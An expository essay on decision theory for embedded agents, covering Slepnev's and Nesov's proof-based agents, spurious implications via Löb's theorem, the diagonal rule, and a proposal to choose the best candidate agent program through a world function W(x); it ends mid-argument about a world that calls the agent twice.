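# Choosing the best agent program instead of the best action

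## Decision problems written as a world program and an agent program

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions. The usual method starts with a function that gives each action a utility, a number measuring how good its outcome is, and picks the action with the highest utility. An embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about, isn't given such a function. It has a description of a world that includes the agent itself, so its choice is one more fact about that world. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the open problems such agents raise, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask what it could mean for an agent to choose a better action over a worse one when it only ever takes one of them.

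One proposal is to rewrite the world as a function of the agent's program, look for the program that maximizes this function, and do what that program would do. The proposal responds to a failure in an older method. This failure is easiest to see in worlds that fit into a few lines of code.

### Two programs without parameters

The older method comes from LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this work first appeared. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the programmer Vladimir Slepnev (2010) described a deterministic world containing a deterministic agent. The world program, world(), computes the utility obtained. The agent program, agent(), returns a number that encodes an action. Neither takes parameters, and world() calls agent(). The agent has the source code of both programs. It can hold its own source code by quining, a standard trick for writing programs that reproduce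 their own text. The task is to write an agent() that makes world() return as high a number as possible, without knowing beforehand which world the agent will face.

The five-and-ten problem is one of the simplest decision problems. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about the money.

```
def world():
    if agent() == 10:
        return 10
    if agent() == 5:
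        return 5
```

Obviously the agent should take the ten. The problem deserves a name only because some reasonable-looking methods take the five.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is harder. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). A reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if it foresaw action 1, and left it empty if it foresaw action 2. As a program:

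```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The line for box2 is the prediction, and the last line is the choice. Both call the same agent(), so an agent that takes both boxes gets 1,000 and an agent that takes one gets 1,000,000.

A program without parameters computes a constant, and it may seem odd to speak of controlling a constant. Vladimir Nesov, who developed these ideas alongside Slepnev, addressed this in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). Replacing each call to agent() in world() with the agent's code leaves nothing that looks like a control variable. Nesov also gave a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs agent2(), a differently written program known to return the same output. An agent that recognized only the visible call to agent() as its own would treat the prediction as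 fixed and take both boxes. Nesov concluded that a problem statement should leave out how the utility depends on the decision, so the agent has to work out the dependence from the definitions of the two programs.

Slepnev's agent looks for proofs because simpler methods can fail. A reader of his 2010 post asked why the agent could not replace each call to agent() with a constant, run the result, and keep the constant that scores best. Slepnev agreed that this works when the calls are explicit, but it misses agent2(). Running world() directly also fails, because world() calls the agent, which would run world() again, endlessly.

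### From programs to a logical theory

Proofs about these programs are usually carried out in Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. Its formulas are only about numbers, but one can encode the text of a program, and any finite run of it, as a number. The claim that agent() halts and returns 5 then becomes a formula of arithmetic. One can also add two constant symbols to the language, A for the actual action and U for the actual utility, with axioms that define A as the output of agent() and U as the output of world(). "A = 5" and "U = 10" are then sentences that the theory may or may not prove.

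Each constant has exactly one value, but the agent works from the definitions, which contain all the structure it can use. Two definitions with the same value can differ greatly in what can be proved from them within a page. The definition of U does not have to be a program, since any axioms that fix a value are enough.

If agent() is an ordinary program that halts and returns 5, Peano arithmetic proves A = 5, because a record of the run is a proof. But the agent has to stop searching for proofs at some point and act, so it can use only the theorems it found before stopping. Slepnev's 2010 method relies on this difference between what the theory can prove and what the agent has proved when it acts.

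### Choosing by action-to-outcome implications

The agent goes through all proofs up to some maximum length and collects the theorems of the form "if agent() = a then world() = u". Nesov calls these implications moral arguments, because proving one can justify taking an action. When the search ends, the agent picks the implication with the largest u and returns its a.

In Newcomb's problem, the text of world() alone implies that the payoff is 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1 and 1,000 if it returns 2. The agent therefore returns 1 and gets 1,000,000.

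The "if" in these theorems is the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The agent takes just one action, so an implication about any other action is true regardless of the utility in its second part. But Slepnev argued that when the agent acts on an implication, it makes the first part true, so the utility in the second part must be the actual one.

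He also argued that the idle implications cause no trouble. Suppose the agent found proofs of two different utilities for action 2. It could then prove agent() ≠ 2 and, with a slightly longer proof, that action 2 yields an enormous utility. The agent would therefore return 2, contradicting its own theorem, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent, meaning that it proves a contradiction. Nobody expects Peano arithmetic to be inconsistent, so each action appears to have a single coherent consequence during the search, even though most of these consequences describe nothing real.

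### Spurious implications

The argument leans on two features of the agent: it compares everything it has found, and it has room left to extend a proof. Take the five-and-ten problem again, with an agent that keeps only one implication for each action, and suppose the theory proves agent() = 5 while the agent is still deliberating. The theory then also proves:

1. agent() ≠ 10, because a program returns only one value.
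2. If agent() = 10 then world() = 0, because the first part is false.
3. If agent() = 10 then world() = 1,000,000, for the same reason, and likewise with any other number.
4. If agent() = 5 then world() = 5, from the text of world().

Line 2 is a spurious implication, true only because its "if" part is false. An agent that keeps lines 2 and 4 compares 0 with 5 and takes the five, which makes agent() = 5 true. If it had kept line 3 instead of line 2, it would have taken the ten and made line 1 false. The agent's choice therefore depends on which of lines 2 and 3 it finds first.

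A reader of Slepnev's post described the same trap in terms of probabilities. In the reader's example, world() returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the agent uses a module that assigns 99% probability to "action 1 implies 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies 5". The agent therefore takes action 2, and both statements turn out true, the first only because the agent did not take action 1. Slepnev remarked that such a module "can be 100% truthful and evil at the same time".

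Slepnev's agent is vulnerable to spurious proofs because it compares actions. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Benja Fallenstein contrasts it with an agent that acts as soon as it proves that its action achieves a fixed goal. That agent uses a single implication, about the action it actually takes, so spurious implications cannot mislead it. They can mislead it if it has a fallback option and departs from it only on a proof that another action yields more. If the fallback is to take the ten, a spurious proof that doing so yields 1 is enough to make the agent take the five.

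Using probabilities instead of proofs does not help much. An agent certain that it will not take the ten has to divide zero by zero to calculate the expected utility of taking it. If the agent is slightly uncertain, it can do the division, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects a right turn to go badly because it expects to be insane when it makes one. If it always turns left for that reason, its reasoning is faulty.

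### Löb's theorem and a self-fulfilling proof

So far the proof of agent() = 5 has been a supposition. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows how a proof of that kind can arise. It applies to Peano arithmetic and to similar theories:

*If the theory proves "if S is provable then S", then the theory proves S.*

With □S for "S is provable", the theorem reads □(□S → S) → □S. It means that Peano arithmetic can prove □S → S only for sentences S that it proves anyway, even though the condition seems harmless, since we expect provable sentences to be true. The theorem also allows proofs that look circular, because to prove S it is enough to prove, inside the theory, that if S is provable, then S is true.

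Slepnev credits Fallenstein with first seeing that spurious proofs threaten this kind of agent. Nesov and another forum member asked for a formal example, and Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, supplied one. (UDT is updateless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Wei Dai that these models try to make precise.) Here the agent program does have an input, a proof P that a separate program hands to it. Action 1 pays 5 and anything else pays 10. With Slepnev's one-letter names written out, the programs are:

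```
def world():
    if agent(prover()) == 1:
        return 5
    return 10

def agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
         agent(prover()) == a implies world() == u, and
         agent(prover()) != a implies world() <= u:
        return a
    otherwise decide in some other way
```

The agent seems careful because it acts only on a proof that some action is best, and it checks the proof first. The proof has to refer to agent(prover()) instead of agent(P), because a statement that quotes the whole proof would be longer than the proof itself.

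Now let X be the sentence "agent(prover()) = 1 implies world() = 5, and agent(prover()) ≠ 1 implies world() ≤ 5". Let prover() search through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and return that proof. X and prover() refer to each other, which quining again makes possible.

1. Suppose X has a proof. Then prover() finds one and hands it to the agent.
2. The agent checks it, finds it valid with a = 1 and u = 5, and returns 1.
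3. world() returns 5. The first half of X is true, since both of its parts are.
4. The second half of X is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if X is provable, X is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the text of the programs, and the theory can carry them out itself. It therefore proves "if X is provable then X".
6. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves X.

The supposition in step 1 is now a fact. The search succeeds, the agent returns 1, and it gets 5 when 10 was available.

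The theory is still consistent, though people who meet this example often assume otherwise, because the agent has accepted that every other action yields at most 5 when the code yields 10 for one of them. As Fallenstein points out, Slepnev's agent uses a sound proof system, one that proves only true sentences. X is therefore true, but its second half is useless, and the agent goes wrong by treating that half as an answer to what would happen if it acted otherwise. Checking proofs more strictly or thinking for longer would not fix this.

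Demski and Garrabrant's agent searches for proofs itself instead of relying on an outside prover. If it finds a proof that taking 5 yields x and taking 10 yields y, with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. By the same argument, with x = 5 and y = 0, it always takes the five if it has enough search time. They admit that they cheated a little by making ten the default. A more even-handed agent, which looks for any proofs about actions and utilities and tries short ones first, takes the ten because the legitimate proofs are very short here.

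That protection is fragile. Slepnev suggests adding a long computation to the branch of world() that returns 10. This lengthens the genuine proof, which has to include the computation, while the spurious proof stays about as long as before because it doesn't depend on that branch. A search that favours actions with short proofs may well find the spurious one first. If the long branch returned 0 instead, the agent might pick the right action because of a spurious proof.

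*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that an agent must know the order in which it searches for proofs to fall into the trap. If agent() = 5 is provable, so are agent() ≠ 10 and "if agent() = 10 then world() = 0". To conclude that the agent takes the five, the theory must also establish that the agent will find a proof of this last statement before any proof that gives a different utility for ten. This step, which depends on the search order, cannot always be available, because the same reasoning would then prove agent() = 10 too, which would be a contradiction.

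### The diagonal rule and its price

The best-known remedy appeared in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), and the rule at its centre is Nesov's. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that tells whether any given program halts, and so whether a given sentence has a proof. The agent uses it in three steps:

1. If the theory proves agent() ≠ a for some action a, return a at once.
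2. Otherwise, find for each action a utility u such that the theory proves "if agent() = a then world() = u".
3. Return the action with the largest u.

Step 1 is the diagonal rule, also called playing chicken with the universe. If the theory proved that the agent would not take the ten, the agent would take it, making the theorem false. A sound theory therefore cannot prove this. It cannot prove "if agent() = 10 then world() = 0" either, since that and the true implication would together yield agent() ≠ 10. Slepnev first wrote that such a proof would make the theory inconsistent, then changed the word to "unsound" after a reader's correction. The theory may be unable to prove what an agent that calls an oracle returns, so a false theorem about that agent need not contradict any other theorem.

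A suitable search order provides the same safeguard. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that starts from the best conceivable outcome and works downwards, taking the first option it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If the agent could prove that it never takes some option, it could also prove that the option leads to the best outcome, and so it would take it. The safeguard covers only the agent's own choices. If High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the procedure may recommend Med when applied to a program that always outputs Low, because "if this program outputs Med, the payoff is 3" is vacuously true.

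Benson-Tilsen considered agents that use an oracle, know their search order, and keep the first implication they find for each action. He proved that starting every search with the highest possible payoff is the only order that guarantees the best action, whatever the actual payoffs are. For example, in the five-and-ten problem, an agent takes the five if it first tries a payoff of 0 for taking the ten and 5 for taking the five. It takes the ten if it first tries a payoff of 10 for both.

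The agent must not be able to prove its own decision before making it, because a proof of agent() = 5 contains a proof of agent() ≠ 10, which triggers the rule. Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying that the agent seems to sabotage what it can know about itself, and he is unsure whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. Whether an agent has to give up this self-knowledge is disputed. The answer depends largely on the form of the implications, which all concern the one actual program doing something it does not do, whereas a world function also has values for programs that really do it.

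## Treating the world as a function of the agent's program

Demski and Garrabrant call an agent "dualistic" if it exists outside its environment and interacts with it only in set ways. Such an agent can treat the world as a function and choose the input. An embedded agent has no such input, but the proposal still gives it a function by changing how the agent's axioms describe the world.

This approach comes from a reader's short comment on LessWrong. The actual world program can stay unchanged, with no parameters and with direct calls to agent(), but in the agent's axioms the world becomes a function, world(X), where X ranges over possible agents. The agent looks for the best X, proves that this X would take some action a, and returns a. It impersonates the best program by copying its output, but doesn't turn into that program.

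Rewriting the axioms doesn't change the real world, because the agent only reasons about a description of it. In the comments on *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov made the related point that world() is part of agent(). He was answering a reader who had concluded that agent() covers only the decision-making, and that everything else about the agent, including its preferences, belongs to world(). On Nesov's view, replacing world() with world(X) means redesigning the agent.

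### Three steps

The comment doesn't define "best" or specify the search. To make it exact, let C be the set of candidate programs and let out(x) be the number program x returns.

1. Define W(x) as the utility that the world program computes when x runs in every place where the agent program occurs.
2. Call x best if x is in C and W(y) ≤ W(x) for every y in C.
3. Let agent() search through proofs until, for some action a, it finds a proof that some best x has out(x) = a. It then returns a.

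The sentence that the agent tries to prove in step 3 is

∃x ∈ C [ ∀y ∈ C (W(y) ≤ W(x)) ∧ out(x) = a ].

In Peano arithmetic, "for every program y in C" becomes a statement about every number with a certain property, and "out(x) = a" is short for "the program encoded by x halts and returns a."

The wording "some best x" matters when there are ties. If the five-dollar bill and the ten-dollar bill were both worth 10, the sentence would be true for either action, and the agent would take whichever it proved first. If step 3 required a proof that *every* best program returns a, the agent would find no proof, even though either action would be optimal.

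A best program may also fail to exist. For example, a world might return 1 − 1/(n+1) for the output n, giving the values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If C contains a program for every n, each candidate has a better one, and the sentence is false for every action. This can't happen when W takes only finitely many values. The definition also assumes that W(x) has a value for every candidate x, which requires the world program to halt when x runs inside it.

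Putting the agent's own program back into W restores the original world program, so W(agent) = world(). Every correct world function satisfies this equation, but some wrong ones do too. For example, the constant function that assigns the actual utility to every x satisfies it, and it's useless for making a choice.

### Newcomb's problem and the five-and-ten problem

For Newcomb's problem, step 1 turns the world program into this:

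```
def W(x):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if out(x) == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if out(x) == 2 else 0)
```

Let C contain two programs, "return 1", which takes the opaque box alone, and "return 2", which takes both boxes.

| Candidate x | Opaque box | Added from the transparent box | W(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "return 1" | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| "return 2" | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

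Since 1,000,000 is at least as large as both values, "return 1" is best, and its output is 1. The agent finds a proof of this and returns 1. The real world program then calls agent() twice, gets 1 both times, and returns 1,000,000.

People who argue for taking both boxes usually compare four cases, one for each combination of prediction and choice. In two of these cases the prediction is wrong. Taking both boxes after a prediction of one pays 1,001,000, and taking one box after a prediction of both pays 0. W never returns either amount, because it uses the same variable for the prediction and the choice, so no candidate program can make them differ.

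In the five-and-ten problem, W(x) is 10 if out(x) = 10 and 5 if out(x) = 5. The world program assigns no utility to any other output, so C has to leave out programs that return something else. With "return 5" and "return 10" as the candidates, the proof is short:

1. "return 5" halts and returns 5, so W("return 5") = 5.
2. "return 10" halts and returns 10, so W("return 10") = 10.
3. C has no other members, so W(y) ≤ 10 for every y in C.
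4. Therefore "return 10" is best, and its output is 10.

The agent takes the ten. To justify taking the five, it would have to prove that W("return 5") is at least 10, which line 1 refutes. Line 2 is about a program that does return 10, so its truth doesn't depend on a false "if" part, and none of these lines begins with "if agent() = 10". It takes a separate argument to explain why the agent may also prove things about its own decision along the way.

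The agent doesn't have to run every candidate. Suppose C contained every program that halts and returns 5 or 10, however long it takes. C would then be infinite, and a loop that ran the candidates one after another would never finish. But W(y) depends only on out(y), which is either 5 or 10, so a proof by two cases shows that no y scores above 10.

### Maximization as a theorem

In the older method, the agent's code contains the rule that picks the implication with the largest utility, and the theory has no concept of a best action. A reader of *Controlling Constant Programs* mistakenly thought the agent had an axiom that let it deduce agent() = 1 from a suitable pair of implications. Nesov replied that the agent doesn't need this axiom, because it is programmed to act on the implications.

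With the world function, the sentence that the agent proves includes the comparison between programs. The theory defines "best", so "some best program returns 1" is a theorem that anyone with the same axioms can check. The only rule left outside the theory is to return a once the sentence about a has a proof. That rule is still needed because some code has to turn the theorem into an action.

The change is a disadvantage when time is short. Suppose there are 100 possible actions and the older agent has proved an implication for 60 of them when it has to stop. It takes the best of the 60. An agent that has worked out W for 60 of 100 candidates hasn't proved that any of them is best, because one of the other 40 might score higher, so it needs a fallback, such as shrinking C to the candidates it has evaluated. The advantage is that a sound theory proves the sentence only for an action that some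 best candidate returns, so the search order can affect the choice only when the best candidates tie.

### Explicit and inferred dependence

W(x) is an explicit statement of how utility depends on a variable, which seems to conflict with Nesov's advice to leave such statements out of a decision problem and let the agent infer the dependence.

*Controlling Constant Programs* recounts the earlier discussion that led to this advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose timeless decision theory was the starting point for this work, had suggested that a decision can control the environment from more points than the agent's actual location. This raised the question of which dependences to write into a problem. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory was the first scheme to infer them automatically, but it left the inference to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Slepnev then gave a definite algorithm.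 In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, he claims priority only for that formalization and credits the ideas behind it to Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky. Nesov calls the result ambient control, because an agent may control its world from anywhere, and part of its task is to find out from where.

To show how an explicit dependence can mislead, Nesov wrote a version of Newcomb's problem that takes the action as a parameter:

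```
def world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

In world3, the agent's output is passed in as the parameter, and the predictor is again agent2(), which has different code from the agent but returns the same output. If agent2() returns 1, then world3(1) = 1,000,000 and world3(2) = 1,001,000. If agent2() returns 2, then world3(1) = 0 and world3(2) = 1,000. Action 2 yields 1,000 more in both cases, so an agent that maximizes over the visible parameter returns 2. But then agent2() also returns 2, and the agent gets 1,000.

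Nesov's remedy is to plug in the parameter and forget where it was. That leaves world3(agent()), a program without parameters, and the agent has to infer the dependence as before.

The same trap awaits anyone who writes down a world function. Suppose the agent, by whatever method, returns 1 in this world. One can put the variable in place of agent() alone, or in place of both agent() and agent2():

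| Candidate x | Variable replaces agent() only | Variable replaces both programs |
|---|---|---|
| "return 1" | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| "return 2" | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Both functions give 1,000,000 for the program the world actually contains, so both satisfy W(agent) = world(). They differ only on a program the world doesn't contain, and they recommend opposite actions. Running the real world can't show which function is right. Only a proof that agent() and agent2() have the same output can justify the last column.

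Substituting programs instead of actions doesn't remove this difficulty, because replacing the visible call still leaves agent2() unchanged. Nesov also noted in the comments on *Controlling Constant Programs* that the agent could appear in the world program under a different name, say agent3(), so there might be no visible call. A literal substitution would then replace nothing, so W would be constant and all candidates would tie for best. The agent would return the first value it proved that some candidate returns.

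So the proposal needs the result of Nesov's inference of dependence before step 1 can begin, and doesn't replace that inference. How an agent could find its own occurrences in an unlabelled world is itself a problem.

### The agent's output as an unknown

A simpler remedy for self-reference would be to keep the agent from using its own source code, so that it can't prove anything problematic about what it will do. The agent would treat its own output as an opaque variable o, work out the utility as a formula in o, and return the value of o that maximizes it. In Newcomb's problem the formula is 1,000,000 if o = 1 and 1,000 if o = 2, so the agent takes one box.

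This works when the problem refers to the agent directly, as Newcomb's problem usually does by asking what you would do with the two boxes. If the problem instead gave a wiring diagram of a brain and left the agent to recognize it as its own, the agent would need its source code at least once, to find the places where o belongs. After that it could ignore the code.

*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a post from March 2012, works out a version of this idea for world programs that call several functions. CDT is causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, and ADT is ambient decision theory, the study of Nesov's ambient control. The post describes a simple causal agent that divides its computing time equally among the functions in the world program and tries to evaluate each one. If a function takes too long, the agent replaces its result with a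 new variable. This gives the utility as a function of several unknowns, one of which stands for the agent's own output. The agent assumes a probability distribution over the others and chooses its output to maximize expected utility.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor P() that is too long to evaluate, let p be the predictor's unknown output and o the agent's output. The utility is 1,000,000 if p = 1, plus 1,000 if o = 2. If q is the probability that p = 1, the expected utility is 1,000,000q for o = 1 and 1,000,000q + 1,000 for o = 2, so the agent takes both boxes whatever q is. If the world program had called the agent under the same name in both places, there would have been one unknown instead of two. In the discussion below the post, its author accepts that even the causal agent would then take one box, and adds that a copy must have a different name and the same source code to be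 modeled properly.

The post assigns the missing step to a separate module called the Correlator, which looks for proofs, up to a certain length, that two functions return the same result. A causal agent has no Correlator, but an agent of Dai's or Nesov's kind does. Once such an agent proves that P() and agent() return the same result, it can treat p and o as the same unknown. It must compare its own code with the predictor's before replacing its code with o, because it needs that code for the proof.

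W(x) and a correctly placed o lead to the same choice in both background problems. But the values of o are only outputs, while the values of x are programs, which also have a text and a running time. An opponent can therefore read and respond to the agent's code when the variable is x, but not when it is o. The agent can also keep its own source code in its axioms next to W, because the search in step 3 doesn't depend on treating its own decision as unknown.

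### Policies that respond to observations

So far the candidates have had no inputs. A more general version lets the program receive observations and return an action for each. Let Env be a function that takes such a program, called Policy, runs a world in which it makes the decisions, and returns the utility. The rule is then

Policy* = argmax Env(Policy),

where argmax means the argument that gives the highest value. The formula covers the earlier cases too, since a program is free to ignore its observations and always return the same action.

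Nesov had already allowed for observations in the comments on *Controlling Constant Programs*. He suggested that the agent's decision can itself be a program with parameters. The agent chooses this program once, without regard to what it has observed, and the program then acts differently depending on the observation. He described this as "unconditionally making a single conditional choice".

Writing the problem with Env is attractive because logical dependence needs no special notation. In Newcomb's problem, Env calls Policy once to fill the opaque box and once to open it. Both calls have the same input, so they return the same result. Env lacks causal decision theory's additional operation for setting the action without changing the prediction.

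Env can also model an imperfect predictor. Suppose Env runs Policy to get the prediction but reverses the result with probability 1 − r, so the predictor is right with probability r. Taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000r, and taking both has an expected value of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − r). One box is better when r is greater than 0.5005, so "return 1" is the best program even with a predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, as long as the predictor's errors are independent of the program and Env returns expected utility.

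The formula leaves out most of what an agent would need to use it. It doesn't specify how to construct Env from knowledge of the world, which is the inference Nesov wanted the agent to perform, or how to search a set of programs that may be infinite. Env may not be computable, for instance if the payoff depends on whether an arbitrary program halts. Two agents that each try to simulate the other may also never finish.

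Argmax also does not specify who does the maximizing. A programmer outside the world can see where the world program ends and the agent program begins, so she can install one agent after another and compare the utilities, which lets her judge approximate methods as well as perfect ones. A planner looking for the shortest tour of twenty cities can measure any proposed tour without knowing which algorithm produced it, and the programmer can likewise use Env to score any agent program without knowing how it was produced. If the best possible program scores 1,000,000 and a quick approximation scores 900,000, the approximation falls 100,000 short, regardless of either program's beliefs about itself. The agent in step 3 has to prove the same ranking from inside the world, using axioms that also describe its own code.

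## Why the agent can know its own decision without contradiction

Axioms that describe the agent's code also determine what the code returns, so an agent that searches for proofs from them may prove its own decision before making it. Such a proof is dangerous for the older agent, which compares action-to-outcome implications, and the diagonal rule exists to prevent it. According to the comment that first proposed world(X), the new agent can prove things about its actual decision without contradiction. The comment gave no derivation, but one can be constructed from the definitions of W and "best".

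### The argument

Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem, with the candidates "return 5" and "return 10", the theory proves agent() = 10 while the agent is still searching.

1. The theory proves a value of W by working out what happens when a candidate runs. The proof that W("return 5") = 5 follows the world program line by line, with "return 5" in place of the agent program. It never assumes that agent() = 5.
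2. W("return 5") doesn't depend on the output of agent(), because x has replaced every occurrence of the agent program.
3. The theory is sound, so any value of W that it proves is the true value.
4. The true value of W("return 5") is 5, so the proof of agent() = 10 can't lead to a proof of any other value.

Consistency would be enough for step 3 here. The record of a run of "return 5" proves that the program returns 5, and a program returns only one value, so a proof of a different value would make the theory inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't check this condition and has to trust its theory, as a mathematician working in Peano arithmetic does.

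Once the theory proves agent() = 10, it still proves vacuous implications such as "if agent() = 5 then W("return 5") = 1,000,000". But to conclude from this that W("return 5") = 1,000,000, the theory would also have to prove agent() = 5, and a consistent theory can't prove both agent() = 10 and agent() = 5. The older agent is vulnerable to such implications because it acts on them without needing a proof of the "if" part.

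Step 1 also avoids the question of what would follow if a deterministic program returned something other than what it returns, which has no agreed answer. Such a supposition is a counterpossible, meaning that it is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, ask which laws of logic the program would then violate and how the violation would affect other programs, and they aren't sure that these questions are meaningful. A world function doesn't raise them, since the program "return 5" really does return 5. *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay about a later relative of updateless decision theory, similarly asks why an agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A.

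### The two agents side by side

Suppose each agent finds a proof that agent() = 10 and has time to continue searching.

| Line | Agent that compares implications | Agent that compares candidate programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent() = 10 | agent() = 10 |
| 2 | agent() ≠ 5 | agent() ≠ 5 |
| 3 | If agent() = 5 then world() = 1,000,000, because the first part is false | W("return 5") = 5, from running "return 5" |
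| 4 | If agent() = 10 then world() = 10, from the text of world() | W("return 10") = 10, from running "return 10" |
| 5 | 1,000,000 is more than 10, so return 5 | 10 is more than 5, so "return 10" is best; return 10 |
| 6 | The action contradicts line 1 | The action agrees with line 1 |

A consistent theory can't lead to the contradiction in the middle column, so the older agent never finds the proof in line 1 with enough time left to reach line 5.

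Nesov noticed that the older agent also has to be ignorant of its utility. Suppose it knows that world() = 10 and then proves from the code that if agent() = 5 then world() = 5. If agent() were 5, world() would have to be both 10 and 5. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent can also prove that taking the five yields 1,000,000, and it takes the five. For the newer agent, world() = 10 and W("return 5") = 5 are facts about two different programs, so they don't conflict.

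So far the agent has proved a decision that is a good one. The self-fulfilling proof in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* was worse, because it led the agent to a bad decision without any contradiction. To see whether the newer agent can fall into the same trap, let S5 be the sentence "some best candidate returns 5", and try to repeat the argument:

1. Suppose S5 has a proof and the agent finds it before any proof about 10.
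2. The agent returns 5, so world() returns 5.
3. W("return 10") is still 10, so S5 is still false.

In the original trap, the agent made the sentence true by acting on it. Here the agent's action doesn't affect how the candidates rank, so this argument can't establish "if S5 is provable then S5", and Löb's theorem can't be applied. If the theory is sound, the agent takes the five only if five is its fallback and it runs out of time before finding the four-line proof that "return 10" is best.

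### Being able to use the proof and being able to find it

The argument shows that a proof of agent() = 10 is harmless, but the agent in step 3 of the proposal usually won't find one, because it stops as soon as it has proved that some best candidate returns 10. Proving agent() = 10 also requires showing that the agent doesn't find a proof of S5 first. A record of the agent's run would show this, but it contains the whole search, so an agent that goes through proofs from shortest to longest would act long before it reached a proof of that size.

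The argument is shorter if we assume that the agent's theory is consistent. The theory proves that "return 10" is the only best candidate, so it refutes S5. A consistent theory cannot also prove S5, so the agent's search can only end with 10. Even if the newer agent were given this conclusion before it started, it would still go through the right-hand column of the table and take the ten.

An announcement of the agent's decision can be true only if the agent acts in line with it. The older agent compares every implication it can find. If it were given the same conclusion and reached the vacuous implication about 1,000,000, it would take the five, and the announcement would be false.

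### An exchange about self-knowledge

In 2012, LessWrong user gRR argued with Nesov over whether an agent has to be ignorant of its own decision. They were discussing agents with enough computing power to simulate their predictor. Such an agent can learn the prediction and, if it knows that the predictor is reliable, infer its own action. gRR thought the trouble came from combining two conditions: the agent knows the prediction beforehand, and it isn't allowed to know its own decision. Nesov had suggested removing the first condition by having the agent decide quickly, without simulating the predictor. gRR wanted to know whether one could remove the second instead.

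gRR called this required ignorance "free will" and considered it a serious limitation. If the agent proved that it would take one box, it could go on to prove that taking two yields ten billion dollars. It would then take two, and its theory would have proved something false. gRR admitted that a well-behaved agent might be impossible without the limitation, but had seen no proof that it was.

Nesov asked gRR to drop the phrase "free will" and look at what the action depends on. An agent chooses well if its action depends on how good the effects of its actions are. It can know its own decision, as long as it doesn't use this knowledge in a way that breaks that dependence. An agent that takes one box *in order to* fulfil a prediction has gone wrong, because its action depends on the prediction instead of on how good the effects are.

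Nesov also rejected the story about the ten billion dollars, because its events can't happen if the theory is consistent. An agent that proved it would take one box would instead have to find an implication that makes it take one box, for example that taking two boxes yields minus $300. The agent would then reach its decision for a worthless reason, even though nothing changes after the proof and the theory is consistent. Nesov considers the diagonal rule useful because it makes the decision independent of any such knowledge, so it is easier to prove that the agent chooses by consequences. With the rule in place and a sound theory, the agent never finds a proof of its decision before it decides.

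gRR replied that this was exactly the limitation in question, and proposed an agent without it, which substitutes candidate programs into the world program after looking for calls that match its own output.

Nesov was right that gRR's contradiction can't arise in a consistent theory, and gRR was right that this alone doesn't show that every good agent needs the limitation. The world function meets Nesov's condition. In the right-hand column of the table, the agent gets from line 3 to line 5 without using line 1, so it doesn't use its knowledge of the decision to make it.

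*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) considers an agent that takes both boxes if it predicts that the predictor expects it to take one. A reader asked whether the predictor would then expect it to take both. An agent that treats knowledge of its own decision as a signal to do something else is hard to predict, which is a disadvantage in Newcomb's problem.

Philosophers have a related debate about decisions made with foreknowledge, meaning knowledge caused by the future event it is about. *Decision and foreknowledge* argues that foreknowledge creates no new problem for causal decision theory, and that some of the apparent problems are really problems for theories of subjunctive supposition, which concern what would be so if something else were so. The parallel is loose, since a proof of agent() = 10 comes from the agent's code and isn't caused by its later action.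 But Nesov's diagnosis is similar, because he also holds that the knowledge itself is harmless and that the problems come from what the agent supposes about the actions it won't take.

### When a call to agent() remains

Step 2 of the argument is the weakest because it requires x to have replaced every occurrence of the agent program. If one remains, the formula for W(x) contains the agent's own output, and the agent can't treat that output as just another fact.

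Consider a world that calls agent() twice and pays 1 if the two outputs differ. They never do, so it always pays 0. If x replaces both calls, W(x) is 0 for every candidate, all candidates tie, and the agent returns the first output it proves to be optimal. If x replaces only one call, the result is

W(x) = 1 if out(x) ≠ agent(), and 0 otherwise.

Let the possible outputs be 1 and 2, with the candidates "return 1" and "return 2".

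1. Suppose the agent finds a proof that some best candidate returns 1.
2. It returns 1, so agent() = 1.
3. Then W("return 1") = 0 and W("return 2") = 1. Only "return 2" is best, so the sentence the agent proved is false.
4. A sound theory doesn't prove false sentences, so the agent never finds such a proof. The same reasoning with 1 and 2 exchanged rules out a proof about 2.

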